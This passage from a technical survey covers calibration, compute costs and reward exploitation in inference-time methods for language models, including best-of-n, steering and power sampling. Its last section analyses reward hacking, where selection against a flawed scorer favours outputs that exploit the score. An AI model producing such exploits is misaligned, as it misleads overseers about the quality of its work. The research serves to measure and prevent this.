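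Most comparisons of this kind stay within one family of methods, such as Li and colleagues' tests of guidance variants at similar precision or the matched comparison of best-of-8 with four particles. It is hard to find studies that compare the diversity of guidance or steering with that of best-of-n at equal quality. For best-of-n, there are curves of reward against KL divergence. *AdaBoN* (2025) cites several studies in which best-of-n often earned about as much reward as reinforcement learning while staying closer to the base model.

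However, two distributions with the same KL divergence from the base can differ in variety. Among the correct answers in the earlier example, A, B and C occur in the ratio 4:1:1, which gives an effective number of 2.4 answers. Always returning A moves the distribution 0.41 nats from this base and reduces the effective number to 1. Returning A 23% of the time and B and C about 39% each also moves it 0.41 nats, but raises the effective number to 2.9.

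## Calibration: whether probabilities still match accuracy

Sharpening a model's output distribution raises the probability of its top answer without making that answer more likely to be correct. This matters when people or programs use that probability to decide whether to accept the answer, check it or ask someone else.

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and computes

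ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |,

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. Its confidence is 15 points too high in one bin and exact in the other, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A method can get a low ECE by always reporting the same number, close to its overall accuracy, as Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). Two other measures detect this. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% has an ECE of zero but a Brier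 score of 0.23. *AUROC* is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, and 0.5 means the confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

### Where the confidence comes from

A program can take a model's confidence from its *output probability*, the probability the model assigns to the answer it wrote. If the same answer can be worded several ways, each wording gets only part of that answer's probability. The program can also ask the model for a number, its *stated confidence*. Or it can draw several answers and use the share that match the most common one, called *sample agreement*.

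A model's calibration can vary greatly with how its confidence is measured. Torrielli and colleagues tested activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations after a program adds those activations to their own. The oracles had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. The Qwen3-8B oracle was right about 40% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.255 for output probability, 0.582 for stated confidence and 0.057 for agreement among twenty samples. Stated confidence was useless on all four oracles, and the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

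### What sharpening does to a calibrated model

Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. Over many questions like this one, A is right 60% of the time. Sharpening the distribution by raising both probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling increases A's probability to 83.5%. A is still right only 60% of the time, so its probability now overstates its accuracy by 23.5 points, and B's understates its accuracy by the same amount. Sharpening does increase the accuracy of a single draw, from 52% to 56.7%, because the model returns A more often.

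A majority vote over 101 samples from the unshifted model returns A about 98% of the time, so voting sharpens the distribution of returned answers even more than the fourth power does. But the votes still split roughly 60 to 40, and the program can report that 60% alongside the answer. If it returns only the winner, users don't see the vote share.

Shifting a model's output distribution doesn't have to destroy its original probabilities. Anyone with the original weights can run the unmodified model on a short answer and compute that answer's probability. This is harder when the answer follows a chain of reasoning, because its probability is then a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it. Estimating that sum still requires samples from the unmodified model.

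Base models are not always calibrated to begin with. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They had to divide the logits by 4.1 to calibrate its output probabilities, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.046. With only two options, the same division would turn 99% into 75%. Sharpening the original probabilities would have made them even more overconfident.

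### Sample agreement depends on the temperature

Sample agreement estimates how probable the most common answer is under whatever distribution the samples came from. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the agreement even if accuracy stays the same. Torrielli and colleagues measured this on their oracles, with twenty samples per question:

| Temperature | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B ECE | Qwen3.6-27B accuracy | Qwen3.6-27B ECE |
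|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 0.334 | 23.3% | 0.479 |
| 0.7 | 41.4% | 0.097 | 23.0% | 0.218 |
| 1.0 | 40.2% | 0.057 | 22.5% | 0.147 |
| 1.5 | 36.7% | 0.083 | 20.6% | 0.103 |

For Qwen3-8B, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well at every temperature, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.83. Temperature mainly affected whether the agreement could be read as a probability. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across the four oracles. Torrielli and colleagues suggest choosing the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy on a few labelled examples, and five labelled secret words were enough for this.

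Even at a good temperature, a model can agree with itself and be wrong. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models and had a judge model group them by meaning. These are the results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, sample agreement |
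|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, and on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Agreement among samples had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations, but it was still poorly calibrated, with errors from 0.17 to 0.67. On SimpleQA, an average of 84% of Claude's samples agreed on an answer, but the chosen answer was right only 48% of the time. The comparison somewhat disadvantages stated confidence, because Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a readable number as 100% confident.

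With few samples, agreement is also biased upward. If two answers are equally likely, the more common one makes up 69% of five samples on average. Wang and colleagues avoid this bias by using half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure its share, and the table shows these held-out figures. With 50 samples, this lowered the ECE by only 0.006 to 0.02. Some of that reduction may come from a second error. When the first half picks an answer that isn't the model's most likely one, the held-out share is too low, which partly offsets the overconfidence.

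### Steering the stated confidence

Activation steering can change how confident a model says it is without changing its answer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two small models answer a question and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. They looked for confidently wrong answers where substituting the correct answer made the model much less inclined to state a high number. The average change in activations over these cases gave an overconfidence direction for each of ten components of the network. They then subtracted a multiple of these directions just before the model stated its confidence. This is the ECE at different strengths (NQOpen contains questions that people typed into Google):

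| Model and dataset | No steering | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.245 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.188 | 0.217 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.295 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.201 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.338 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.318 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

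Moderate steering improved calibration in every test. Strengths above about 0.6 made calibration clearly worse for Qwen and changed little for Llama, except on MMLU, where Llama was still improving at 0.8. The setting with the lowest ECE wasn't always the best. For Llama on PopQA, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, so the stated probabilities became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

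The direction seems to contain little information about the truth. When Zhao and colleagues used a plausible wrong answer instead of the correct one, Qwen's preference for high numbers fell almost as much. Steering along this direction probably lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. That improves calibration in a model that is overconfident on average, but would worsen it in an underconfident one.

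In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) instead adjust the steering for each question. They train a linear probe, a simple regression on the model's activations, to predict how often the model will answer a question correctly. They then pick the steering strength that should make the stated confidence match this prediction. On MATH, the ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The model has to state its confidence in a separate run, because steering it while it solved the problem lowered its accuracy. The improvement probably comes mostly from the probe, and a system that only needs a number could report the probe's prediction directly.

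Confidence steering can also change how often a model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They built a steering vector from the difference between questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and questions where it barely did. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

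Across all questions, right answers rose from about 20% to 50% and wrong answers from about 14% to 43%. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The experiment shows that the vector can control how readily the model answers, but not that it improves calibration. The vector may also act partly on the decision to abstain. In a statistical breakdown by Kumaran and colleagues, shifts in confidence explained 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision explained another 26%.

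### When best-of-n picks the most confident answer

Selection can also damage calibration if the score rewards confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (May 2026) that this can happen even with what they call a noiseless scorer. In their setting, each sampled answer comes with a confidence, and a system approves the answer only if that confidence reaches a threshold. The proof covers tasks where the model's true chance of success is below the threshold, so every approved answer is overconfident. If the scorer always ranks more confident answers higher, drawing more samples makes the selected answer more overconfident.

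Suppose a model is right half the time, the threshold is 70%, and its confidence is spread evenly between 70% and 100%. A single sample has an average confidence of 85%. The winner of best-of-4 averages 94% and the winner of best-of-16 averages 98%, but both are still right only half the time.

A "noiseless" scorer here ranks draws perfectly by confidence, but it can't necessarily identify correct answers. A weaker version of the result says that best-of-n is at least as overconfident as a single draw. It requires only that the scorer never rank a less confident approved answer above a more confident one. Both versions assume that no two draws have the same score, that some draws reach the threshold, and that the chance of success is the same whichever draw wins.

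It is realistic to assume that some tasks are too hard for the model, and ties are rare with a reward model. The assumption about ranking is much less realistic. Lovén and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reward models favour confident-sounding answers, but this tendency has exceptions, and they note that with enough of them best-of-n can reduce the error. The assumption of a fixed chance of success is also a serious limitation, because a good scorer is meant to pick right answers more often than chance.

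In their experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B, calibration depended heavily on the score used to choose among samples. The experiment used 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks, and took confidence from the model's token probabilities. The score compared each draw's confidence with whether its answer was correct, and in some runs added a bonus for reaching the threshold. Without the bonus, best-of-32 cut the Brier score from about 0.55 to 0.27. With the largest bonus, the Brier score was about 0.39, 41% worse than without the bonus but still better than a single draw.

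This scorer violated the proof's ranking assumption in 64.4% of the selections where the assumption applied. Lovén and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a selector that always satisfied it, and the bonus still made calibration worse. They also tried a score that ignored correctness and rewarded confidences close to 0% or 100%. At a threshold of 70%, the samples selected by best-of-32 then had an average confidence of 96% and a Brier score of 0.60, which was worse than for a single draw. This second test is probably closer to the danger in practice, where a scorer doesn't have access to the correct answers.

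A system that uses best-of-n should therefore not treat the model's confidence in the winning sample as the probability that it is correct. The winner's score is also unreliable for this, because choosing the highest of many scores biases it upward. Agreement across all the samples avoids both problems, provided the answers are short enough to group.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Labelled examples can be used to correct a model's confidence without changing the model or the selection rule. Platt scaling, for instance, fits an S-shaped curve that converts reported confidence into expected accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compared it with their best steering results in four cases. Platt scaling had the lower ECE in all four, ranging from 0.008 to 0.036, compared with 0.020 to 0.103 for steering. Steering had an advantage in this comparison, because they chose its strength on the same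 questions they used to report results.

Torrielli and colleagues likewise found that fitting a correction on half of their data gave nearly every method a low ECE. Rescaling can't make an uninformative confidence score informative, so AUROC is more useful for comparing methods once labels are available. Output probability had an AUROC close to that of sample agreement on three of their four oracles, and it required one generation instead of twenty.

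None of these studies compares a shifting method with a selection method on the same model at equal accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues come closest. They measure sample agreement at several temperatures on steered models, but they compare ways of reading confidence from one model rather than ways of improving its answers. A fair test would compare steering or guidance with best-of-n at matched accuracy, fitting the same correction to both before comparing their Brier scores and AUROC.

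## Compute: what each method costs and when it pays

Comparing methods at matched accuracy also requires measuring how much compute each one uses. This depends mostly on the number of forward passes. One pass runs the network on one text for one token, or on one picture for one denoising step. Waiting time also depends on whether the passes run in parallel. A graphics processor has to read the model's weights from memory at every step, whether it is extending one text or 64. While the hardware has spare capacity, generating many texts in parallel therefore takes little longer than generating one.

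The table shows the compute each method needs to return one output that ordinary sampling would produce in T passes. It also shows the memory each method needs beyond ordinary sampling, which is mostly the *cache* of attention keys and values for each unfinished text.

| Method | Forward passes | Scoring calls | Extra memory | Waiting time | One-off preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | T | 0 | none | T steps | none |
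| Classifier-free guidance | 2T, fewer if some steps go unguided | 0 | one more text or picture | up to twice as long | training with a blank condition |
| Reward-gradient guidance | T, plus backpropagation | one per guided step | reward model and stored activations | longer at each guided step | a differentiable reward |
| Activation steering | T | 0 | one vector | almost unchanged | contrasting responses, search for layer and strength |
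| Optimized prompt | T, plus reading the longer prompt | 0 | cache for the added tokens | slightly longer | hundreds to thousands of rollouts |
| Best-of-n | nT | n | up to n − 1 more caches | the longest of n answers, if parallel | a scorer |
| Markov chain with m rewrites (QAlign) | about T(1 + m/2) | m + 1 | reward model | all passes in sequence | a reward model |
| N particles | NT | N per check, or none for the power distribution | up to N − 1 more caches | T slower steps | a reward model, or nothing |

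Even with unlimited hardware, best-of-n takes longer than drawing one sample because the longest answer must finish before the best can be chosen. If answers average 600 tokens with a standard deviation of 200 and follow a bell curve, the longest of eight averages about 885 tokens.

### Why distance is expensive for selection

Selecting one of n independent samples can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so it cannot exceed ln n. Reaching a KL divergence of d nats therefore takes at least e^d samples, whatever the selection rule.

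Best-of-n takes more draws than this minimum. Its KL divergence is about ln n − 1 for large n, so reaching 5 nats takes about e⁶, or 400, draws. Drawing until an output reaches a set score takes the minimum number of draws on average.

| Distance moved | Minimum draws | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 3 | 6 |
| 3 nats | 20 | 54 |
| 5 nats | 148 | 402 |
| 10 nats | 22,000 | 60,000 |

Shifting methods avoid this growth. If a model answers in Latin once in a million samples, an instruction that makes it always answer in Latin moves the distribution by at least 13.8 nats but adds only a few tokens to the prompt. Doubling the steering strength or the guidance weight adds no forward passes. However, shifting methods give less control than selection over where the distribution ends up.

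The same exponential appears in the theory of importance sampling, the reweighting method behind weighted voting. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that roughly e^KL draws are necessary and sufficient if the log density ratio stays close to its average under the target.

With e⁶ (about 400) times fewer draws than the threshold, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate puts all of its weight on outputs that the target would hardly ever produce. Above the threshold, the proof guarantees only slow improvement. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) derives an error term that falls with the fourth root of the number of draws, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their upper bounds may be loose, so real accuracy could improve faster.

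### What resampling along the way saves

Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A sampled proof is entirely correct one time in 1,024, so finding a correct one takes 1,024 samples on average, or 10,240 steps. If a checker can spot a wrong step immediately, the program only has to resample that step. It then needs two attempts per step on average, or 20 steps in total.

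Selecting among finished proofs and checking each step both end up 6.9 nats from the base distribution. The numbers of samples needed for the ten steps multiply when selecting among finished proofs, but only add up when checking each step. Particle methods reduce compute in the same way by copying promising partial outputs.

Real scorers score partial solutions inaccurately. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analyse this using the *Bellman error*, the gap between the scorer's estimate for a partial solution and the value implied by its own estimates one step later. They prove that if this error is at most on the order of 1/T for reasoning of T steps, particle methods reduce the computation required from exponential to polynomial in T.

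The condition makes sense because small errors compound. An error factor of 1.1 per step grows to almost 14,000 over 100 steps, while a factor of 1.01 grows only to 2.7. Longer reasoning therefore needs a more accurate scorer at every step, which is hard to achieve with a learned reward model.

### When a prompt search pays for itself

Suppose a prompt search uses 10,000 generations, and a single answer with the new prompt is as good as best-of-8 with the old one. Each query then needs one generation instead of eight, so the search has saved as many generations as it used after 10,000 / 7, or about 1,430, queries. In general, if preparation uses C generations and makes a single answer as good as best-of-n, the two methods have used the same number of generations after C / (n − 1) queries.

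The same search breaks even with best-of-2 after 10,000 queries and with best-of-64 after 159. GEPA, which averages 3,936 rollouts, would break even with best-of-8 after 562 queries. A steering vector built from 1,000 generated responses would do so after 143, not counting the search for a layer and a strength.

Smaller overheads barely change the result. If the longer prompt adds 10% to the compute for each generation, and scoring adds 10% to each of best-of-8's draws, the break-even point moves from 1,430 to 1,300 queries. The assumption of equal quality matters far more. If the new prompt only matches best-of-4, breaking even takes 3,333 queries. If it matches best-of-400, breaking even takes only 25 queries.

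A team that replaces its model every few months has only that long to recoup the compute it spent optimizing a prompt, since the prompt may not suit the next model. For a single hard problem, drawing more samples is usually the better choice because there are no later queries to benefit from an optimized prompt.

### Measured costs of power sampling

Karan and Du estimate that their Markov chain generates mT²/(4B) tokens for an answer of T tokens, with m rewrites after each block of B tokens. With ten rewrites, blocks of 192 tokens and an average answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The estimate leaves out the first draft of each block and simplifies the sum. A fuller formula from Azizi and colleagues gives a multiple of about 12 for the same settings. The multiple grows with the length of the answer, because a rewrite can start anywhere in the text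 so far. At 10,000 tokens, it is 130 even by Karan and Du's formula.

Azizi and colleagues timed the chain and their particle method, Power-SMC, on the same hardware. These are waiting times relative to ordinary sampling:

| Model | Chain, MATH500 | Power-SMC, MATH500 | Chain, GPQA | Power-SMC, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.3 | 1.61 | 30.6 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.2 | 1.46 | 37.8 | 0.97 |
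| Phi-3.5-mini | 16.1 | 3.14 | 19.3 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 1.55 | 43.0 | 1.47 |

The paper's headline speed-up of 17.6 times comes from Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. Across all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the speed-up ranges from about 5 to 40 times. In one case, Power-SMC took 0.76 times as long as ordinary sampling. Generating 64 texts in parallel can't be faster than generating one text of the same length, so differences in answer length probably explain part of the range.

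Power-SMC also needed little extra memory. With 64 particles, Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 18.4 GB on MATH500, compared with 15.5 GB for a single answer. The program reads the prompt once for all particles, and after resampling, identical copies share a cache until their texts diverge. The timings come from a standard Hugging Face setup without a specialised inference engine. On a busy server, other users' requests would compete for the spare capacity that lets 64 texts run in parallel with little added time.

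*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chain with lookahead. Under the power distribution, a token's probability is proportional to p0(token)^α × ζ, where ζ is the sum of its possible continuations' probabilities, each raised to the power α. The method estimates ζ by generating eight continuations for each of eight candidate tokens. This cut the time per problem more than tenfold for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, and for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, from 4.1 minutes to 0.36. The smallest speedup was 2.5-fold, from 0.63 minutes to 0.25 for DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA.

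Speed-ups from different papers are hard to compare because a faster inference engine speeds up any algorithm. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the original chain and their two versions in the same engine, vLLM. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the original took 356 seconds per GPQA problem and the faster of the two versions took 74. The faster version skips blocks where the model was confident, rewrites only within the current block, and tries five candidates at once. At the recommended settings, it was 3.5 to 3.8 times as fast as the original on MATH500 and 9.3 to 9.8 times as fast on HumanEval, and its average accuracy over eight runs was at least as good.

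This method saves time but not necessarily tokens. On MATH500 it generated up to 27 tokens for every token of the final answer, probably two to three times as many as the original chain, but it ran the candidates in parallel. Parallel work was also somewhat less effective. Ten sequential rounds of five candidates reached 73.5% accuracy, while 50 sequential rounds of one candidate reached 75.1%.

Parallel chains can do better if they exchange texts. Theodoropoulos and colleagues ran four linked chains on Qwen3-8B in 37.2 seconds per problem, compared with 36.1 for one chain, but the caches grew from 0.86 to 3.21 GiB. The increase in time was larger on Qwen3.5-9B, where three chains took 75.4 seconds and one took 43.8. A single Qwen3-8B chain still scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower than the linked chains on four benchmarks when it was given enough extra rewrites to generate as many tokens.

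Majority voting is a less demanding alternative to all of these samplers when answers are short enough to match. Ji and colleagues tested it with 16 samples, which use about as many tokens as the original chain but can all run at once. On MATH500, voting beat the chain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (78.9 to 74.8) and DeepSeek-Math-7B (46.2 to 42.4), but lost for Qwen2.5-7B (67.0 to 70.6). On GPQA, it lost for all three models, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. For math problems with a numerical final answer, it makes sense to try voting before building a Markov chain.

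### Deciding when to stop drawing

Best-of-n draws n samples for every prompt, even when the second is already excellent. If the best answer so far is at quantile u, a new draw beats it with probability 1 − u and then improves the quantile by (1 − u)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − u)²/2, and it makes sense to stop once this gain is too small to justify the compute for another draw.

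If another draw is worth making only when it raises the expected quantile by at least 0.001, the rule stops at the first draw whose quantile u is at least 0.955. It uses 22 draws on average and returns an answer with an average quantile of 0.978. Best-of-n needs 44 draws to reach the same average.

That reduction by half assumes that the distribution of scores is known in advance, but in practice the program has to estimate it while drawing samples. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) reports the same reward as best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer generations on two sets of chat prompts. *BEACON* (2025) updates its estimate of the scores' mean and spread as it draws samples, and draws more of them when the scores vary more.

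Drawing 22 answers one at a time takes about 22 times as long as drawing one. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) limits sampling to two parallel batches. The method times the first batch and draws a second only if the expected gain outweighs the predicted extra generations and waiting time. A slow first batch suggests that the second will be slow too, because a long prompt or a busy server affects both.

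For a second batch of N draws, the expected gain in quantile is

(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1)) / (N + 1).

Suppose the best of the first batch is at u = 0.9 and the second batch would have eight draws, for an expected gain of 0.032. If the penalty is 0.0005 per generation and 0.002 per second of waiting, the second batch is worth drawing if it takes 5 seconds (a total penalty of 0.014) but not if it takes 20 (0.044). At u = 0.98 the expected gain is only 0.0015, so the program should stop even if the second batch were instant.

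In simulations, the method matched best-of-n's reward with less generation and waiting combined. Taking the first batch's time into account helped most when waiting times varied a lot and the first batch's time predicted the second's well. The simulations supplied the exact expected waiting time for the second batch, which a real system would have to estimate from its logs.

Jacobson and colleagues cite two 2023 applications as examples of deployed systems that run best-of-n while handling many requests at once. Their analysis assumes that only a small share of a server's requests use an adaptive rule to decide whether to stop or continue. If most did, those decisions would themselves change how busy the server is.

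## Reward exploitation when selecting by a flawed score

When the score is flawed, drawing more samples can make the returned answer worse. In best-of-n, a candidate can win because it is good or because the score overrates it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a badly overrated one. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions. When several bidders estimate what an item is worth, the highest bid usually comes from someone whose estimate was too high, so the winner tends to overpay.

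### How the error grows with n

Suppose that the score equals true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error averages zero over ordinary draws, but on average it makes up half of any high score. The winner of best-of-4 has an average score of 1.46, of which 0.73 is quality and 0.73 is error. For best-of-1,000, the average score is 4.58, with 2.29 of each. As the number of draws grows, the score overstates the winner's quality by more, but that quality also keeps rising on average, so extra draws do no harm even though half of the score is noise.

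Quality falls if the highest scores go mostly to bad outputs. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, and correct answers score 0.9. Most wrong answers score 0, but 1% of all outputs are wrong answers that exploit a flaw in the score and get a 1. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever the pool contains one. It returns a correct answer only when the pool contains a correct answer and no exploits, which happens with probability 0.99^n − 0.89^n.

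| n | Correct answer returned | Exploit returned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 33% | 4% | 0.34 |
| 23 | 73% | 21% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99% | 0.999 |

Accuracy peaks at 23 draws. Someone who watched only the average score would see steady improvement all the way to 500.

### When wrong answers have the longer tail

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that, with real scores, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one draw to two therefore helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With many draws, only the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers matter.

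If both distributions are bell curves, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A higher mean gives a fixed advantage, while the advantage of a wider spread keeps growing. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the wider spread, the best incorrect score catches up at around

n* = exp( (μ_correct − μ_incorrect)² / (2 (σ_incorrect − σ_correct)²) ).

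Suppose that correct answers score 1 point higher on average. Then n* is about 7 if the standard deviation of the incorrect scores is 0.5 larger than that of the correct scores, and nearly 3,000 if it is only 0.25 larger. The formula is very sensitive to small differences in spread, and it gives only the order of magnitude of the best n.

Yano and colleagues checked this pattern on answers that Brown and colleagues collected, 10,000 for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. They scored the answers with six reward models chosen from the top of a recent ranking. Correct answers had the higher average score, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall as n grows. Even when selection eventually favors correct answers, the failure rate may fall only as a power of n with an imperfect scorer, whereas it falls exponentially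 with a perfect checker.

They also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. After at least 32 draws, the rule fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. Sampling stops if the other curve is wider and the number of draws has passed the estimated n*. They tested the rule with the reward model that caused the most declines. On problems where plain best-of-n got worse with more draws, the rule gave higher accuracy with far fewer draws. On the other problems it did not raise accuracy, since there was no decline to prevent. The rule depends on correct answers having the higher average score, which may not hold on the problems where a reward model is most wrong.

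### Measurements with a stand-in for true quality

Plotting true quality against n takes reliable judgements of thousands of outputs, more than people can provide. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the workaround that most later studies use. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimized outputs against the proxies. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, then levelled off or fell.

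At a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning produced less improvement and less over-optimization than best-of-n, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. Larger base models started from better outputs and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment to ask how much more preference data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on new prompts. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality is at most

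σ √( 2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

If p is 1%, 3,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.9σ. Moving more than 4.1 nats from the base model, a distance best-of-n reaches at about 165 draws, cannot raise that limit. With 100 times as much data, the limit rises to 4.2σ, at 8.7 nats or about 16,000 draws. More data therefore makes it safe to draw many more samples, but improves quality only modestly.

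The measured peaks fit this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line in M explained only 57%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminished, even when random noise flipped a third of the labels. However, these experiments measure how well a small reward model learns to match a large one's preference labels. They leave out any errors in the large model's predictions of what people want, so the real problem could be worse.

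### At most one turning point

Khalaf and colleagues prove that the curve of true quality against selection strength usually has a simple shape. Let q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score quantile u. Under best-of-n, the average quality of the winner is ∫ q(u) n u^(n−1) du, and its rate of change as n grows is

∫ q′(u) u^n |ln u| du.

As n grows, u^n shifts weight towards the highest quantiles. If quality rises with the score up to some quantile and falls above it, this integral can change from positive to negative, but not back. The same holds for best-of-Poisson and for tilting by the score's quantile. True quality therefore only rises, only falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

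| True quality as the score rises | True quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Keeps improving |
| Rises, then falls | Improves, then declines ("reward hacking") |
| Falls, then rises | Declines, then improves ("reward grokking") |
| Falls throughout | Declines from the start |

In the two middle rows, the turning point can also lie below n = 1, in which case only the later trend is visible.

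The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues call "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" doesn't imply that a decline has to happen. An imperfect score, such as the one in the example with half noise, can misrank many outputs and still belong in the top row, as long as higher scores mean higher quality on average.

They also state the theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose outputs are good if their score is in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good output with probability 0.5^n + 0.99^n − 0.9^n. This probability falls from 59% at n = 1 to 37% at n = 3, rises to 71% at n = 25, and falls back to 37% by n = 100. The theorem requires quality itself to change direction at most once as the score rises. This assumption is plausible for many reward models, but it needs to be checked.

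### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

If there is only one peak, a program can search for it. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, starts from a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a measurement of true quality. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and finds the n at which the slope of true quality is zero:

∫ q(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

In the example with exploits, the solution is n = 23. Soft best-of-n fixes the number of draws and uses λ to set how strongly the score affects the choice among them. For this method, HedgeTune finds the λ at which true quality and score quantile are uncorrelated among the returned outputs.

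In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy's relationship with true quality for the top 5% of 60,000 outputs. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. In another test, they trained small proxies on the preferences of a larger reward model, and tuning again avoided the decline in true quality. When a proxy disagreed with the larger model throughout, the best setting was not to select.

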